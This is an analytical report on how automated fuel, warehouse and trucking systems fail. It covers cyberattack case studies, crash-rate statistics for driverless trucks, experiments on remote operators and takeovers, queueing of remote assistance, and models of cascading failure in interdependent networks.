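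In July 2021 three robots collided on the grid at Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London, and started another fire. The fire damaged less than 1 per cent of the grid, but Ocado had to close the building and cancel orders. It began reopening the warehouse about a week later and estimated the lost sales at about £35 million. A small fire could stop the whole site because the robots shared one grid in one building. At the fuel terminals, by contrast, the equipment was ready to use as soon as the software was restored.

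### What made the consequences small or large

| Case | Trigger | Automated function lost | Manual fallback | Days to recover | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oiltanking Deutschland, 2022 | Cyberattack | Truck loading at 11 terminals | None that worked on a useful scale | About 17 to 20 in Hamburg | 233 filling stations disrupted, trucks rerouted |
| Dutch and Belgian terminals, 2022 | Cyberattack | Cargo documents | Documents by hand, with slower loading | Delays of up to 7 | Barges diverted to nearby terminals |
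| Colonial, 2021 | Operator's shutdown after a cyberattack | The whole pipeline | One section, while stocks lasted | 5.5 to restart, 8 to normal | About 16,000 stations empty at the peak |
| Nagoya, 2023 | Cyberattack | Container records and truck handling | Truck handling suspended | 2.5 | 37 ships delayed |
| United Natural Foods, 2025 | Cyberattack | Ordering and invoicing | Paper orders at reduced volume | 21 | Gaps on shop shelves |
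| Asahi, 2025 | Cyberattack | Ordering and shipping in Japan | Telephone, fax and paper | About 64 for electronic orders | Rivals restricted some products |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Faulty update | About 8.5 million computers | Varied by customer | 10 for about 99 per cent | Airlines, ports and many other businesses |
| Ocado Andover, 2019 | Fire at a charging point | A whole warehouse | None on site | More than 700 | Orders moved or lost |
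| Ocado Erith, 2021 | Robot collision and fire | A whole warehouse | None on site | About 7 to a partial restart | Orders cancelled |

The length of a stoppage is a poor predictor of the harm it causes. Oiltanking's German terminals were out of service for about three times as long as the Colonial pipeline, yet far fewer filling stations were affected. The difference was due partly to the size of the two businesses and partly to their place in the network. Oiltanking was one of many storage companies, so trucks could load at other depots. Much of the south-eastern United States had no other pipeline with enough spare capacity to replace Colonial, and ships and trucks could carry only part of the missing fuel.

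Stored fuel helps only if people can get to it. Oiltanking's German tanks could hold more than a month of the terminals' normal throughput, but the fuel in them could not be loaded because the loading racks had failed. Germany also keeps national reserves equal to 90 days of net imports. According to BSI, these are spread around the country so that they can quickly relieve a regional shortage. The reserves reassured people in 2022, even though other depots could meet demand. A filling station's most useful stock is the fuel already in its own tank, which panic buying can use up in a day or two.

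Another attack described by BSI also suggests that alternative suppliers are important. In March 2022 a German oil trader with a Russian parent company shut down all its systems after an intrusion. Some contractors at first refused to help restore them because they were unsure whether sanctions allowed it. The company was still running in emergency mode when BSI's report went to press. BSI saw no noticeable shortage, but warned that a longer disruption could have made fuel scarcer.

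The effect of losing software also depends on what the software did. In February 2022 an attack on a satellite service cut off remote maintenance for about 5,800 wind turbines. The turbines kept running because each could control itself without the link, and BSI judged that the power supply was probably unaffected. At Oiltanking, by contrast, loading a truck depended on the software that was lost.

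Manual processes worked best for handling information. Staff at the Dutch and Belgian terminals, United Natural Foods and Asahi could fill in forms or telephone customers while machinery still did the physical work. They were slower than the software, but they knew what a correct order looked like. Staff could do little where software also performed safety checks, as at the German loading racks, or where robots were the only way to reach the goods, as at Ocado. Colonial was an intermediate case, because people could run a pipeline section by hand but only with planning and practice.

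These cases don't show how quickly staff lose manual skills they no longer use. Measuring this would require comparing sites that practise working by hand with similar sites that don't, and the published accounts rarely describe any such practice. The cases also differ in too many ways to rank the explanations precisely. Researchers who model cascading failure try to avoid this problem by changing one condition at a time. The cases do give some support to rules that require companies to keep a manual fallback, provided the companies test how much work it can handle.

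Rerouting tankers to other depots kept the German shortage small, but this would be harder with driverless tankers. A human driver can go to an unfamiliar depot the same day if the depot grants access and the driver knows its loading procedure. A driverless tanker could do so only if its developer had already included the road and the depot in its operational design domain, and if the depot had a way to load it without a driver. An operator that relies on other depots as backup would have to prepare those routes in advance.

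## Crash statistics for driverless trucks and what they can prove

A crash rate for driverless trucks requires a count of crashes and a count of miles driven. Both come mostly from the companies that run the trucks. So few driverless trucks are on the road that even perfect counts could not yet show whether they are safer than trucks with drivers.

### What the counts include

Most of Aurora's driverless miles had an observer in the cab. FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware* reported that an observer had ridden in the company's earlier driverless trucks since their debut. Trucks without observers started work just after the end of June, and Aurora's driverless total rose by only about 60,000 miles between then and early October. Apart from some early runs, the other 440,000 or so miles had an observer aboard. If the observer never touches the controls, as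 Aurora says, those miles are still fair evidence about the driving. They are weaker evidence about what happens after a breakdown, when the observer helped.

Companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA. A crash can count if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it, whoever was at fault, so a company can't avoid a report by handing control to a person just before impact. But the reports leave out mileage, so readers can't calculate a crash rate from them alone.

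Aurora publishes a narrower figure. In its *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025), the company claimed "zero Aurora Driver-attributed collisions" after 100,000 driverless miles. The Aurora Driver is its automated driving system. Aurora (2026) repeated the claim after "hundreds of thousands" of miles. The claim does not show how many collisions the company attributed to someone else.

A company's own attribution of fault is the weakest of the available measures, because the company is judging its own system, as TuSimple did when it first blamed its 2022 crash on human error. It can also hide the failures that matter most in a driverless truck. If a truck brakes for no reason or stops in a live lane and a car hits it from behind, the company may blame the car's driver.

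Ordinary trucks also have no matching figure, since national statistics count crashes regardless of who caused them. Comparing Aurora's zero with the national rate would leave out crashes caused by other drivers for Aurora but include them for ordinary trucks.

Others often drop the qualification when they repeat the claim. AllInvestView's investor page, *Aurora Innovation Inc. Class A Common Stock*, changed the October 2025 wording to "zero safety incidents", and Rallies made a similar change in its headline, *Aurora Innovation Hits 250K Incident-Free Miles*. Safety groups want more detail. According to Land Line, the Truck Safety Coalition complained of "a scarcity of information" about the technology when it objected to the federal exemption for warning beacons.

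### The rule of three

A longer crash-free record is stronger evidence of a low crash rate. If crashes happen independently at a constant average rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn), where e is about 2.718.

To find the highest rate that fits a clean record reasonably well, set that chance at 5 per cent:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n.

If the true rate were above 3/n, a record with no events would occur less than one time in 20. Statisticians call 3/n the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate, and they call this shortcut the rule of three. The true rate may be far lower than the bound.

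If Aurora's trucks had no crashes of any kind in 500,000 driverless miles, which is a generous assumption, the upper bound on their crash rate would be 3 divided by 0.5 million, or 6 crashes per million miles. Federal estimates put the rate for all large trucks at roughly 1.5 police-reported crashes per million miles. Aurora's record would therefore be consistent with a crash rate four times the average for large trucks, or with one well below it. At the average rate, human-driven trucks would average 0.75 crashes over the same distance and have a 47 per cent chance of none.

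Fatal crashes are much rarer. An illustrative rate of 1.5 per 100 million miles is close to the recent American figure for crashes involving large trucks. Aurora's upper bound of 6 per million miles, or 600 per 100 million, is 400 times as high. Ordinary trucks would cover 500,000 miles without a fatal crash more than 99 times out of 100, so the absence of one is almost no evidence that driverless trucks are safer.

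### Two hundred million miles

By the same formula, the trucks must drive 200 million miles (3 ÷ 1.5 × 100 million) without a fatal crash for the upper bound to fall to 1.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, did this calculation for cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016) and got a longer distance, 275 million miles, because they used a lower death rate.

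How long that takes depends on the size of the fleet. AllInvestView reported that trucks hauling for the carrier Werner each drive more than 4,000 miles a week, or about 208,000 a year, while Rallies reported that Aurora's target was over 250,000 miles a year. Neither site is a strong source, but a figure between the two is physically plausible, since 225,000 miles a year is about ten hours of driving a day at 60 miles an hour.

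| Trucks | Miles a year | Time to drive 200 million miles | Fatal crashes a year at the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6.75 million | About 30 years | 0.1 |
| 200 | 45 million | 4.4 years | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 225 million | 11 months | 3.4 |
| 30,000 | 6.75 billion | 11 days | 101 |

If Aurora reached its planned 200 trucks at the end of 2026 and stayed at that number, the proof would not be available until 2031, after the date set for the expansion to 30,000. The fleet must therefore grow before anyone can have this proof, and a larger fleet would cause more deaths if the trucks turned out to be unsafe. If they were twice as dangerous as average, a fleet of 200 would be in one or two fatal crashes a year, which could easily be mistaken for bad luck. A fleet of 30,000 would be in about 200 a year, instead of the 100 expected at the average rate, so the danger would soon be obvious, but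 only after people had died.

This is an argument for expanding the fleet in steps. Aurora's manufacturing partner Roush was aiming for a rate of 1,000 trucks a year, and a fleet of that size could drive the 200 million miles in 11 months. Waiting for that evidence before adding the next 29,000 trucks would delay the plan without stopping it.

Driving 200 million miles without a fatal crash is a hard test to pass. Trucks of average safety would be expected to have three fatal crashes over that distance, with only a 5 per cent chance of having none. Trucks twice as safe would still fail more than three times in four. After a single fatal crash, the distance needed for the same bound rises to about 316 million miles. A failed test therefore does not prove that the trucks are dangerous, and a fleet that is modestly safer than average would probably need many more miles to demonstrate it.

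The benchmark is also uncertain. The national rate covers all roads, but Aurora's trucks mostly use interstates, which have fewer fatal crashes per mile. If a fair benchmark were half the national rate, the trucks would need to drive 400 million miles.

### California's thresholds

California requires companies to test autonomous vehicles with a safety driver, and then without one, before applying for commercial deployment. Heavy vehicles must complete 500,000 test miles at each phase, ten times the requirement for light ones, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The company must also prepare a safety case.

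The total before deployment is therefore a million miles. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* says companies may drive up to 400,000 of them in other jurisdictions. The roads there must be the same as or comparable to those in the application, and California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* lists road type, speed, climate and signage among the points of comparison. The department will have to decide, for example, how much credit to give miles driven on the flat route from Dallas to Houston when a company applies to cross the mountain pass between Fresno and Los Angeles.

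A million miles is half of one per cent of the 200 million needed to assess the fatal crash rate. Even a million miles with no crashes would leave an upper bound of 3 crashes per million miles, twice the average rate of police-reported crashes. Combining the two phases can also make the trucks look safer than they are, because a safety driver may have prevented some crashes in the first 500,000 miles.

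The thresholds make more sense as a screen for faults that cause frequent crashes. A fault that causes a crash every 50,000 miles would lead to about ten crashes in 500,000 driverless miles. Ten trucks, each driving 225,000 miles a year, could complete that phase in about three months, so the delay is modest.

The department used to collect reports of every disengagement, meaning every time the automated system was switched off during a test. Companies argued that this figure mixed precautionary and routine handovers with dangerous ones, and California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2025) agreed. Companies now report only the times when a test driver took over because a malfunction or degradation had stopped the system from driving reliably.

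The companies were right that the old count was a poor measure of safety, because a cautious driver could make a good system look bad. But the new count may miss errors a system makes while its equipment works as built, as in the Cruise and Uber crashes. If a safety driver had stepped in just before either collision, a company that defined "malfunction" narrowly might have concluded that none had occurred.

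Crash data gathered under the rules will not include fuel tankers, because the rules bar automated vehicles from carrying hazardous loads that need a warning placard under federal regulations, as bulk petrol and diesel do. A good safety record with general freight would be weak evidence that automated tankers are safe, because a tanker crash can add a fire or a spill to the collision.

### What robotaxis have shown

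Robotaxis have driven enough miles to support firmer conclusions. In the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues (2025), researchers at Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles of the company's driverless trips with human driving in the same cities. They took the crashes from reports to NHTSA and counted them regardless of fault, which avoids the problem with Aurora's measure.

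Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 87 to 99 per cent. Crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse were also significantly rarer. The researchers had an interest in the outcome, Waymo supplied the mileage, and human crash records are incomplete, but only a very large error in the benchmark could explain the gap. There were still too few deaths to test separately.

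The result is good evidence that an automated system can drive more safely than people on some roads. It doesn't transfer to heavy trucks, partly because the largest improvement came at intersections, which motorways lack. The robotaxis in the study also drove mainly on city streets, where a car can often stop within a few lengths. A truck on a motorway can weigh up to 80,000 pounds and must detect obstacles much further ahead. Aurora and Kodiak also use different software from Waymo's. Truck developers could use the study's method once their trucks have driven enough miles.

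### Evidence that arrives sooner

Developers can learn something about safety sooner from less severe crashes than from fatal ones, because they are more common. By federal estimates, large trucks are in roughly 35 injury crashes per 100 million miles. Under the rule of three, driverless trucks would need to drive about 8.6 million miles without an injury crash to show a lower rate with 95% confidence. A fleet of 200 trucks could drive that far in ten weeks.

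That would be useful evidence, far better than a count of attributed collisions. But using it to predict deaths assumes that automated trucks have about the same mix of minor and fatal crashes as human drivers, which may not be true. A system that never gets tired could avoid most small collisions but, on rare occasions, fail to recognise a stationary vehicle and hit it at full speed, as in the two BlueCruise crashes. Comparing impact speeds as well as crash counts would help reveal this.

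Near misses are even more frequent. California now collects data on hard braking, which a fleet can record automatically. But a truck brakes hard only for something it has detected. Uber's car began to slow 0.2 seconds before it hit the woman. If she had been a few steps further on, the car might have passed behind her without braking, and the log would not have included a near miss.

The count can also rise for harmless reasons, such as braking for a shadow. A company can lower it by making its software slower to brake, though Uber did this to limit false alarms. Knowing the cause of each event would help separate these cases, but the California DMV dropped a proposal to collect this information after companies objected to the work involved.

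Simulation can produce any number of miles. A developer can replay a recorded near miss with the pedestrian walking faster, or place a stopped car around a thousand different bends. This is a good way to find faults and to check that a new software release still handles old situations.

Simulated miles can't be used as n in the rule of three unless the simulator presents situations as often as they occur on the road and accurately reproduces the truck's sensors and software. A simulator that always starts with a working computer could run for a billion miles without revealing the start-up fault behind the TuSimple crash.

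As part of a wider safety case, data from minor crashes, near misses and simulation can justify a modest expansion before the fatal-crash figures exist. Minor crashes deserve the most weight because they are actual outcomes on real roads. Near misses and simulation are more useful for finding problems than for showing that none remain.

### Faults that reach every truck at once

The rule of three treats each mile as an independent trial. That is reasonable when one truck misjudges one merging car, but not when a faulty software update can cause crashes in every truck that installs it. For that kind of fault, the number of trials is closer to the number of updates than to the number of miles.

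Suppose that none of the four software releases with which Aurora widened its operating conditions contained a fleet-wide fault. The 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the chance that the next release contains one would then be 53 per cent (1 − 0.05^(1/4)). The real chance is surely much lower, since engineers test each release, but four releases are too few to show that. Bringing the bound down to 1 per cent would take about 300 clean releases, or 25 years at one a month.

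Going from 200 trucks to 30,000 cuts the time needed for the fatal-crash comparison from years to days, but it adds almost no evidence about the danger of a faulty update, because all 30,000 trucks may receive the same update on the same night. The larger fleet also greatly increases the harm such an update could do.

Averages can also hide such an event after it has happened. If a fault once in ten years stopped thousands of trucks in their lanes and caused 50 fatal crashes in an hour, those crashes would add about 0.07 per 100 million miles over the 67.5 billion miles that 30,000 trucks would drive in a decade. That is about 5 per cent of the average rate, so a fleet with a good everyday record would still look safer than human drivers.

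Many fleet-wide failures don't appear in crash figures. Waymo's stalled cars in San Francisco got in the way of emergency crews, but crash figures don't count stops without a collision. Apollo Go's safe miles in Wuhan also could not have ruled out the stoppage there.

California's new reports cover part of this gap, because companies must also record when a driverless vehicle becomes immobilised. Permit forms also include the software version, and California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) says this will let the department track risks by version. To recognise a common cause, analysts would also need the time and place of each stop. An annual total does not distinguish fifty stops spread over a year from fifty within ten minutes, although only the latter could close a motorway.

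## Experiments on remote operators and human supervisors

Driverless trucks, robotaxis and pipelines still depend on people for situations the automation can't handle. Crash statistics don't show how well those people do the job, but experiments can test parts of it.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why supervising automation is hard. She wrote mainly about process plants, where engineers automated what they could and left the operator to watch the automation and take over when it failed. A failure usually means that something unusual is happening, so the operator needs more skill than normal, yet skills fade without practice. Experienced operators bring a process to a new setting smoothly, while beginners overshoot and have to correct. She argued that an expert may perform like a beginner after a long period of only watching.

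An operator who takes over suddenly has little sense of what the plant has been doing. People who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely intervene.

Her paper is an argument based on earlier studies, not an experiment. She was describing operators who had once run their plants by hand, and noted concern that later generations would lack that experience. Some remote staff for trucks may already lack experience of driving one. Aurora (2026) told Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating remote assistance, that its assistants need only an ordinary driving licence, though it has retrained some commercially licensed drivers for the work.

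### Taking over from the automation

A safety driver in the cab may have only seconds to take the wheel. Researchers usually study this in a driving simulator, measuring how long a person takes to resume control from the automation after an alert sounds. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of takeover studies, found an average of 2.72 seconds, but the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 65 miles an hour, a truck covers about 260 feet in 2.72 seconds and more than a third of a mile in 19.79 seconds. Takeover time varies so much with the driver, the traffic and the urgency that the average is a poor predictor for any particular truck.

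A driver can take over quickly but badly, because they may grab the wheel before understanding what is ahead. According to *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), earlier experiments showed that mental load and understanding of the situation also affect how well people take over. Researchers therefore measure braking, steering and the time left before a collision, as well as takeover speed. Steering is especially important in a truck because a swerve that is harmless in a car can tip over a loaded trailer.

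The usual experiments differ greatly from freight work. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a study from Delft University of Technology, simulated a car approaching a collision on a two-lane motorway. Participants worked on a memory task until three beeps and a written message told them to take over, seven seconds before they would have reached the collision. The alert came only 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started driving, so the experiment can't show how someone reacts after four uneventful hours.

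*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) used a full-scale simulator to record steering, throttle and braking in the first seconds after 41 people took back control. The participants came from a local university and, on average, were 23 years old and had been driving for less than four years. Most truck drivers are older and have driven far more. Experience may help them, but the 2025 review cites evidence that older drivers typically take longer to resume control, so the study's results could overstate or understate how well truck drivers would take over.

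The review also includes 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, with mean takeover times between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. These figures are close to a best case if the drivers were watching the road, as test drivers should. Uber's operator and the San Antonio BlueCruise driver were not watching the road.

### Long shifts and sudden requests

Bainbridge relied on vigilance experiments by the psychologist Norman Mackworth for the effect of long monitoring. In the best known, people watched a pointer move round a dial in small steps and reported an occasional double step. They missed more of these after the first half hour. Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot watch for rare events effectively for longer than about half an hour, so an automatic alarm has to do it. That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because Mackworth's participants still caught most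 of the double steps, but missing even a small share is serious when the rare event is a pipeline rupture.

Even with an alarm, someone has to notice if it stops working, and at Buncefield nobody did. Making operators write down the readings is a weak remedy because, as Bainbridge pointed out, people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Remote assistants at Aurora and Waymo avoid part of this problem, because they don't watch the vehicles and only respond when one sends a request for help. But they may go from having little to do to having too much. Kröger and Brettin (2026) argue in *Automated vehicles* that a sudden demand for effort after a quiet period is likely to cause more errors, especially in shift work. They base this on earlier literature and did not run an experiment.

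Aurora's assistants work 12-hour day or night shifts, with breaks away from the desk. Tesla told the senator that its remote staff typically spend 7.5 hours of a shift working in their seats. Aurora records every session, so it could easily compare the accuracy of advice in the first and eleventh hours of a shift. Outsiders have no good way to judge how long these shifts should be until a company publishes such a comparison.

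### Remote driving under delay

A remote driver sees the road slightly late, and the vehicle receives each command late. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) tested six delays, from zero to half a second. Participants steered a small mobile robot along a set route as quickly and accurately as they could, while the researchers recorded its speed and path and the participants' brain activity. The same delays would be more dangerous in a truck, which travels 48 feet in half a second at 65 miles an hour.

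*Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) notes that, in earlier research, remote driving worked better with small, stable delays than with highly variable ones. A driver can learn to steer slightly early to compensate for a constant delay, but not for one that keeps changing, as it may on a truck's mobile connection over hundreds of miles.

*5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) measured a lag of up to 750 milliseconds between a remote driver's steering and the vehicle's response over about 250 seconds of driving. The vehicle's own steering system caused much of the lag, so a faster network would not have removed it. The researchers considered their system safe below 20 kilometres an hour. In 750 milliseconds, a vehicle moves about 14 feet at that speed and 71 feet at 65 miles an hour, roughly the length of a tractor and trailer.

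The experiment in *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026) used full-size vehicles on a test circuit. Each participant drove the course remotely three times, using a different display each time, and rated the display's usability and their own workload after each lap. Using real vehicles makes the results more convincing than those from a simulator. But the tasks, such as a tight turn between cones, imitated driving in a car park, so the study offers little evidence about motorways.

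Companies that let staff drive vehicles remotely keep the speed low. Tesla's staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car from a fast lane onto the adjacent shoulder at 2 miles an hour, but said in February 2026 that it had used the tool only in training. Aurora's trucks do not accept remote steering or braking.

A remote driver can also lose the connection to the vehicle. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, consider this happening while the driver guides a vehicle through roadworks outside its operational design domain, where the automated system may be unable to stop it safely. They propose allowing remote driving only where the vehicle can still reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

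### Joining a scene by video

A remote assistant has to understand a situation without having seen it develop. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons why an automated car might have stopped, including a software error, flash ice and a passenger's behaviour. Before the car moves again, the assistant must work out which reason applies, whether the problem has gone and whether moving would be riskier than staying. Their analysis covers private cars. A truck's remote assistant would also have to consider the trailer and load, which the cameras may not fully show.

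Laboratory studies test only some of these skills. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) compared a visual display, a vibrating wearable device and the two together as ways to monitor simulated vehicles for hazards. Hazards could appear in eight positions around a ground vehicle or 14 around an aircraft. After each trial, participants reported the hazards they had perceived and rated their own awareness and workload. Such ratings are weak evidence, because people can feel well informed and be wrong. Monitoring a vehicle is also different from connecting to it after it has stopped.

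A more direct test would show remote assistants the same stopped truck with 5, 15 or 60 seconds of earlier video, then count how often they gave wrong advice. The results would also help companies decide how much recorded video to send with each request.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. All seven companies the senator questioned had said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. A vehicle can check whether a suggested path is clear, but it is less able to check the answer to a question it could not resolve itself.

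### A queue of 1,000 vehicles

A remote team can quickly fall behind when many vehicles need help at once. Suppose, for illustration, that 15 assistants serve 1,000 vehicles and each request takes 30 seconds. Each assistant can answer 120 requests an hour, so the team can answer 1,800. If every vehicle needs help once an hour, the assistants are busy 56 per cent of the time (1,000 ÷ 1,800).

Call centres use the Erlang C formula to estimate the chance that a caller has to wait. With N staff, and requests that keep A of them busy on average, the chance is

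P = W ÷ (S + W),

where W = (A^N ÷ N!) × N ÷ (N − A), and S is the sum of A^k ÷ k! for k from 0 to N − 1.

With N at 15 and A at 8.33, P is about 2.7 per cent. Vehicles that wait get an assistant after 4.5 seconds on average. A manager looking at these figures might well decide that the team was too large.

Now suppose a storm makes every vehicle send a help request after every six minutes of driving. If no vehicle had to wait, the fleet would send more than 9,000 requests an hour, about five times as many as the staff can answer. The formula no longer applies, because it assumes that requests arrive at the same rate however long the queue gets. Waiting vehicles send no new requests, so the arrival rate falls as the queue grows. The queue stops growing when that rate reaches 30 a minute, the most the staff can answer.

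At that rate, each of the 1,000 vehicles gets an answer once every 33.3 minutes (1,000 ÷ 30). It spends six of those minutes driving, half a minute with an assistant and about 27 minutes waiting.

| | One request an hour | One request per six minutes of driving |
|---|---|---|
| Staff busy | 56% | 100% |
| Average wait | About 0.1 seconds | About 27 minutes |
| Vehicles waiting at any moment | Almost none | About 805 |
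| Vehicles driving at any moment | About 990 | About 180 |

Doubling the team to 30 or halving the time per answer would still leave a wait of about ten minutes. The company would need at least 77 assistants to keep up, and most of them would be idle on an ordinary day. Letting the vehicles proceed without asking, where that is safe, removes the load altogether. Waymo chose this approach after its San Francisco backlog.

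*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) describes the same problem on a national scale. It estimates that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States if each vehicle needed five minutes of help every 397 hours. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at any moment, nearly eight times the number of operators, and an event that stopped automated driving there could leave them all needing help at once. The 397-hour figure comes from Waymo's 2018 test data in California, so the staffing estimate is out of date. If vehicles needed routine help less often, a smaller staff would be justified, and the shortage in an emergency would be worse.

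In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) modelled a remote support service in which requests arrive in groups. One uncertain vehicle creates many tasks, because the software simulates several possible futures and sends each to a different person. They found remote support much more efficient than a safety driver in every car. A blackout instead creates one task from each of many vehicles. To staff for a blackout, a company would have to estimate how many vehicles a single event could affect, which past averages don't show.

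Waymo told Markey that about 70 assistants were on duty at any given time, which its statement to San Francisco had left unclear. The number doesn't show whether the team is large enough, because Waymo and the six other companies refused to say how often their staff intervene.

Zoox, a robotaxi company, said it reduces the number of available cars when its remote staff are too busy. This limits new demand on those staff but does not help cars that are already stuck. Aurora said that a truck whose request for help goes unanswered would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, though there could be too little space to do so in a storm.

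### Confirming, advising and driving

Remote staff are most useful when a situation requires knowledge the vehicle lacks. An assistant can interpret an unusual road closure, phone someone at the site or talk to a police officer. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), an essay that builds on Bainbridge's paper, argues that engineers tend to treat variation in human performance as a fault, although procedures and automation depend on people adapting when the plan doesn't fit. Kröger and Brettin expect outside help to remain indispensable at least while automated vehicles are being introduced.

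Every request to a remote operator adds delay, and a whole fleet may depend on one team. Waymo spreads its remote assistants over four centres and reassigns work if one fails. This protects against a fire or network fault at a single centre, but not against a surge in requests. The argument for remote staff is therefore strongest when vehicles rarely need help and can wait somewhere safe.

Confirming a vehicle's plan is the easiest task for a person because it is quick, so it is also the task a company can most easily overuse. Waymo said that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an assistant answers. Some of those requests may be useful precautions, but any that a car could safely do without add avoidable work for assistants in an emergency.

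Advising a vehicle makes better use of human judgement than steering it remotely. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) tested an interface through which a person gives a vehicle commands instead of steering it. Its 14 participants had extensive experience of operating ground vehicles remotely, so they were more representative of real operators than the students usually recruited. The test took place over Zoom and assessed usability, so it does not show that their advice would be safe in live traffic.

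Markey's office criticised Waymo for using assistants in the Philippines, where the median one-way delay is about 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 in the United States. That difference is small next to the seconds a person needs to read the scene and answer. The school bus case is a better reason for concern, because a wrong answer can be dangerous even if it arrives quickly.

Of the three tasks, remote driving has the weakest support. The experiments give some reason to allow it at very low speed, for example to move a stopped vehicle out of a lane, but none to rely on it at motorway speed. Aurora rules it out entirely, which avoids the danger of delayed steering commands. But if an Aurora truck stops in a live lane and cannot move itself, it has to stay there until someone reaches it.

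## Models and simulations of errors spreading through supply networks

Errors can pass from one company to another, as when a power cut stops petrol pumps or a wrong sales figure triggers a delivery that nobody needs. Researchers use simplified models of supply networks to study how such errors spread.

### How fuel, trucks, electricity and communications need each other

Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, sorted the links between infrastructures into four types:

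- Physical: one system needs what another produces or carries, as a filling station needs the petrol in a truck.
- Cyber: one system needs information from another, as a loading rack needs an order from the terminal software.
- Geographic: two systems are close enough for one event to damage both, as a flood might where a pipeline and a telephone cable cross the same bridge.
- Logical: the link runs through markets, rules or people's decisions, as when panic buying helped to empty Florida's filling stations during the Colonial shutdown.

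An article from the Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016) noted that most analyses concentrate on physical and cyber interdependencies. This is a serious gap for fuel distribution because buyers' reactions can do more harm than the original fault.

The table shows what each system in the left-hand column needs from the other three.

| | Fuel | Trucks | Electricity | Communications |
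|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel distribution | – | Delivery to stations | Pipeline pumps, loading racks, station pumps | SCADA, orders, card payments |
| Trucks | Diesel | – | Pumps to refuel them, depot equipment | Dispatch, remote assistance |
| Electricity | Fuel for repair crews and backup generators | Replacement parts | – | Control of the grid |
| Communications | Diesel for backup generators | Delivery of that diesel | Mains power | – |

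The links form loops. In a long power cut, mobile-phone masts run on batteries and then on diesel generators, if they have them. Trucks must refill the generators, but they load at racks that need electricity, and dispatchers need the phone network to direct them. How long each system can keep running depends on the size of its batteries and tanks.

Operators may not know about such loops. *System and Sector Interdependencies*, a handbook chapter, reports a US commission's conclusion that technical complexity could hide them until a major failure occurs.

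### Two networks that collapse together

The best-known model of such a loop is in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010). It has two networks, for example power stations and the computers that control them. Random links join the nodes within each network, and every node also depends on one partner in the other network. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main cluster of its own network.

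A cascade runs as follows:

1. The researchers remove a random share of the nodes in the first network, and the partners of those nodes fail.
2. Some of the remaining nodes in the first network have now lost their connection to its main cluster. They fail, and so do their partners.
3. The second network has different links, so the losses there isolate a different set of nodes. These fail and take their partners in the first network with them.
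4. The process repeats until a round causes no new failures or no main cluster is left.

Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial removal, k the average number of links per node, and S the share still working at the end. For a single random network,

S = p(1 − e^(−kS)).

The bracket is the chance that a node has at least one link to the working cluster. With two networks, a node and its partner each need such a link, so the bracket is squared:

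S = p(1 − e^(−kS))².

The collapse is abrupt because the bracket is squared. When S is small, the bracket is roughly kS. A single network can shrink gradually because a small cluster can hold together as long as pk is above 1. In the coupled networks, the right-hand side becomes roughly pk²S², which is less than S once S is small enough. A small cluster therefore can't hold together, and the system keeps either a large working core or none. Buldyrev and colleagues calculated that the core disappears when pk falls below 2.4554.

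Solving the two equations with four links per node gives these results:

| Nodes removed at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |

More than a third of the coupled system still works after 38 per cent of the nodes are removed, but removing 40 per cent destroys it. Before the final collapse, losses can slow enough to look like recovery. In the 40 per cent case, 30 per cent of the nodes still work after eight rounds, and that share is falling by less than two percentage points per round. The losses then accelerate, and nothing works after about 15 rounds.

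Highly connected nodes, or hubs, help a single network survive random losses, but they are a weakness in the coupled model because a hub may depend on a poorly connected partner that fails early. Refineries and large tank terminals are hubs, so it is worth finding out which small systems they depend on.

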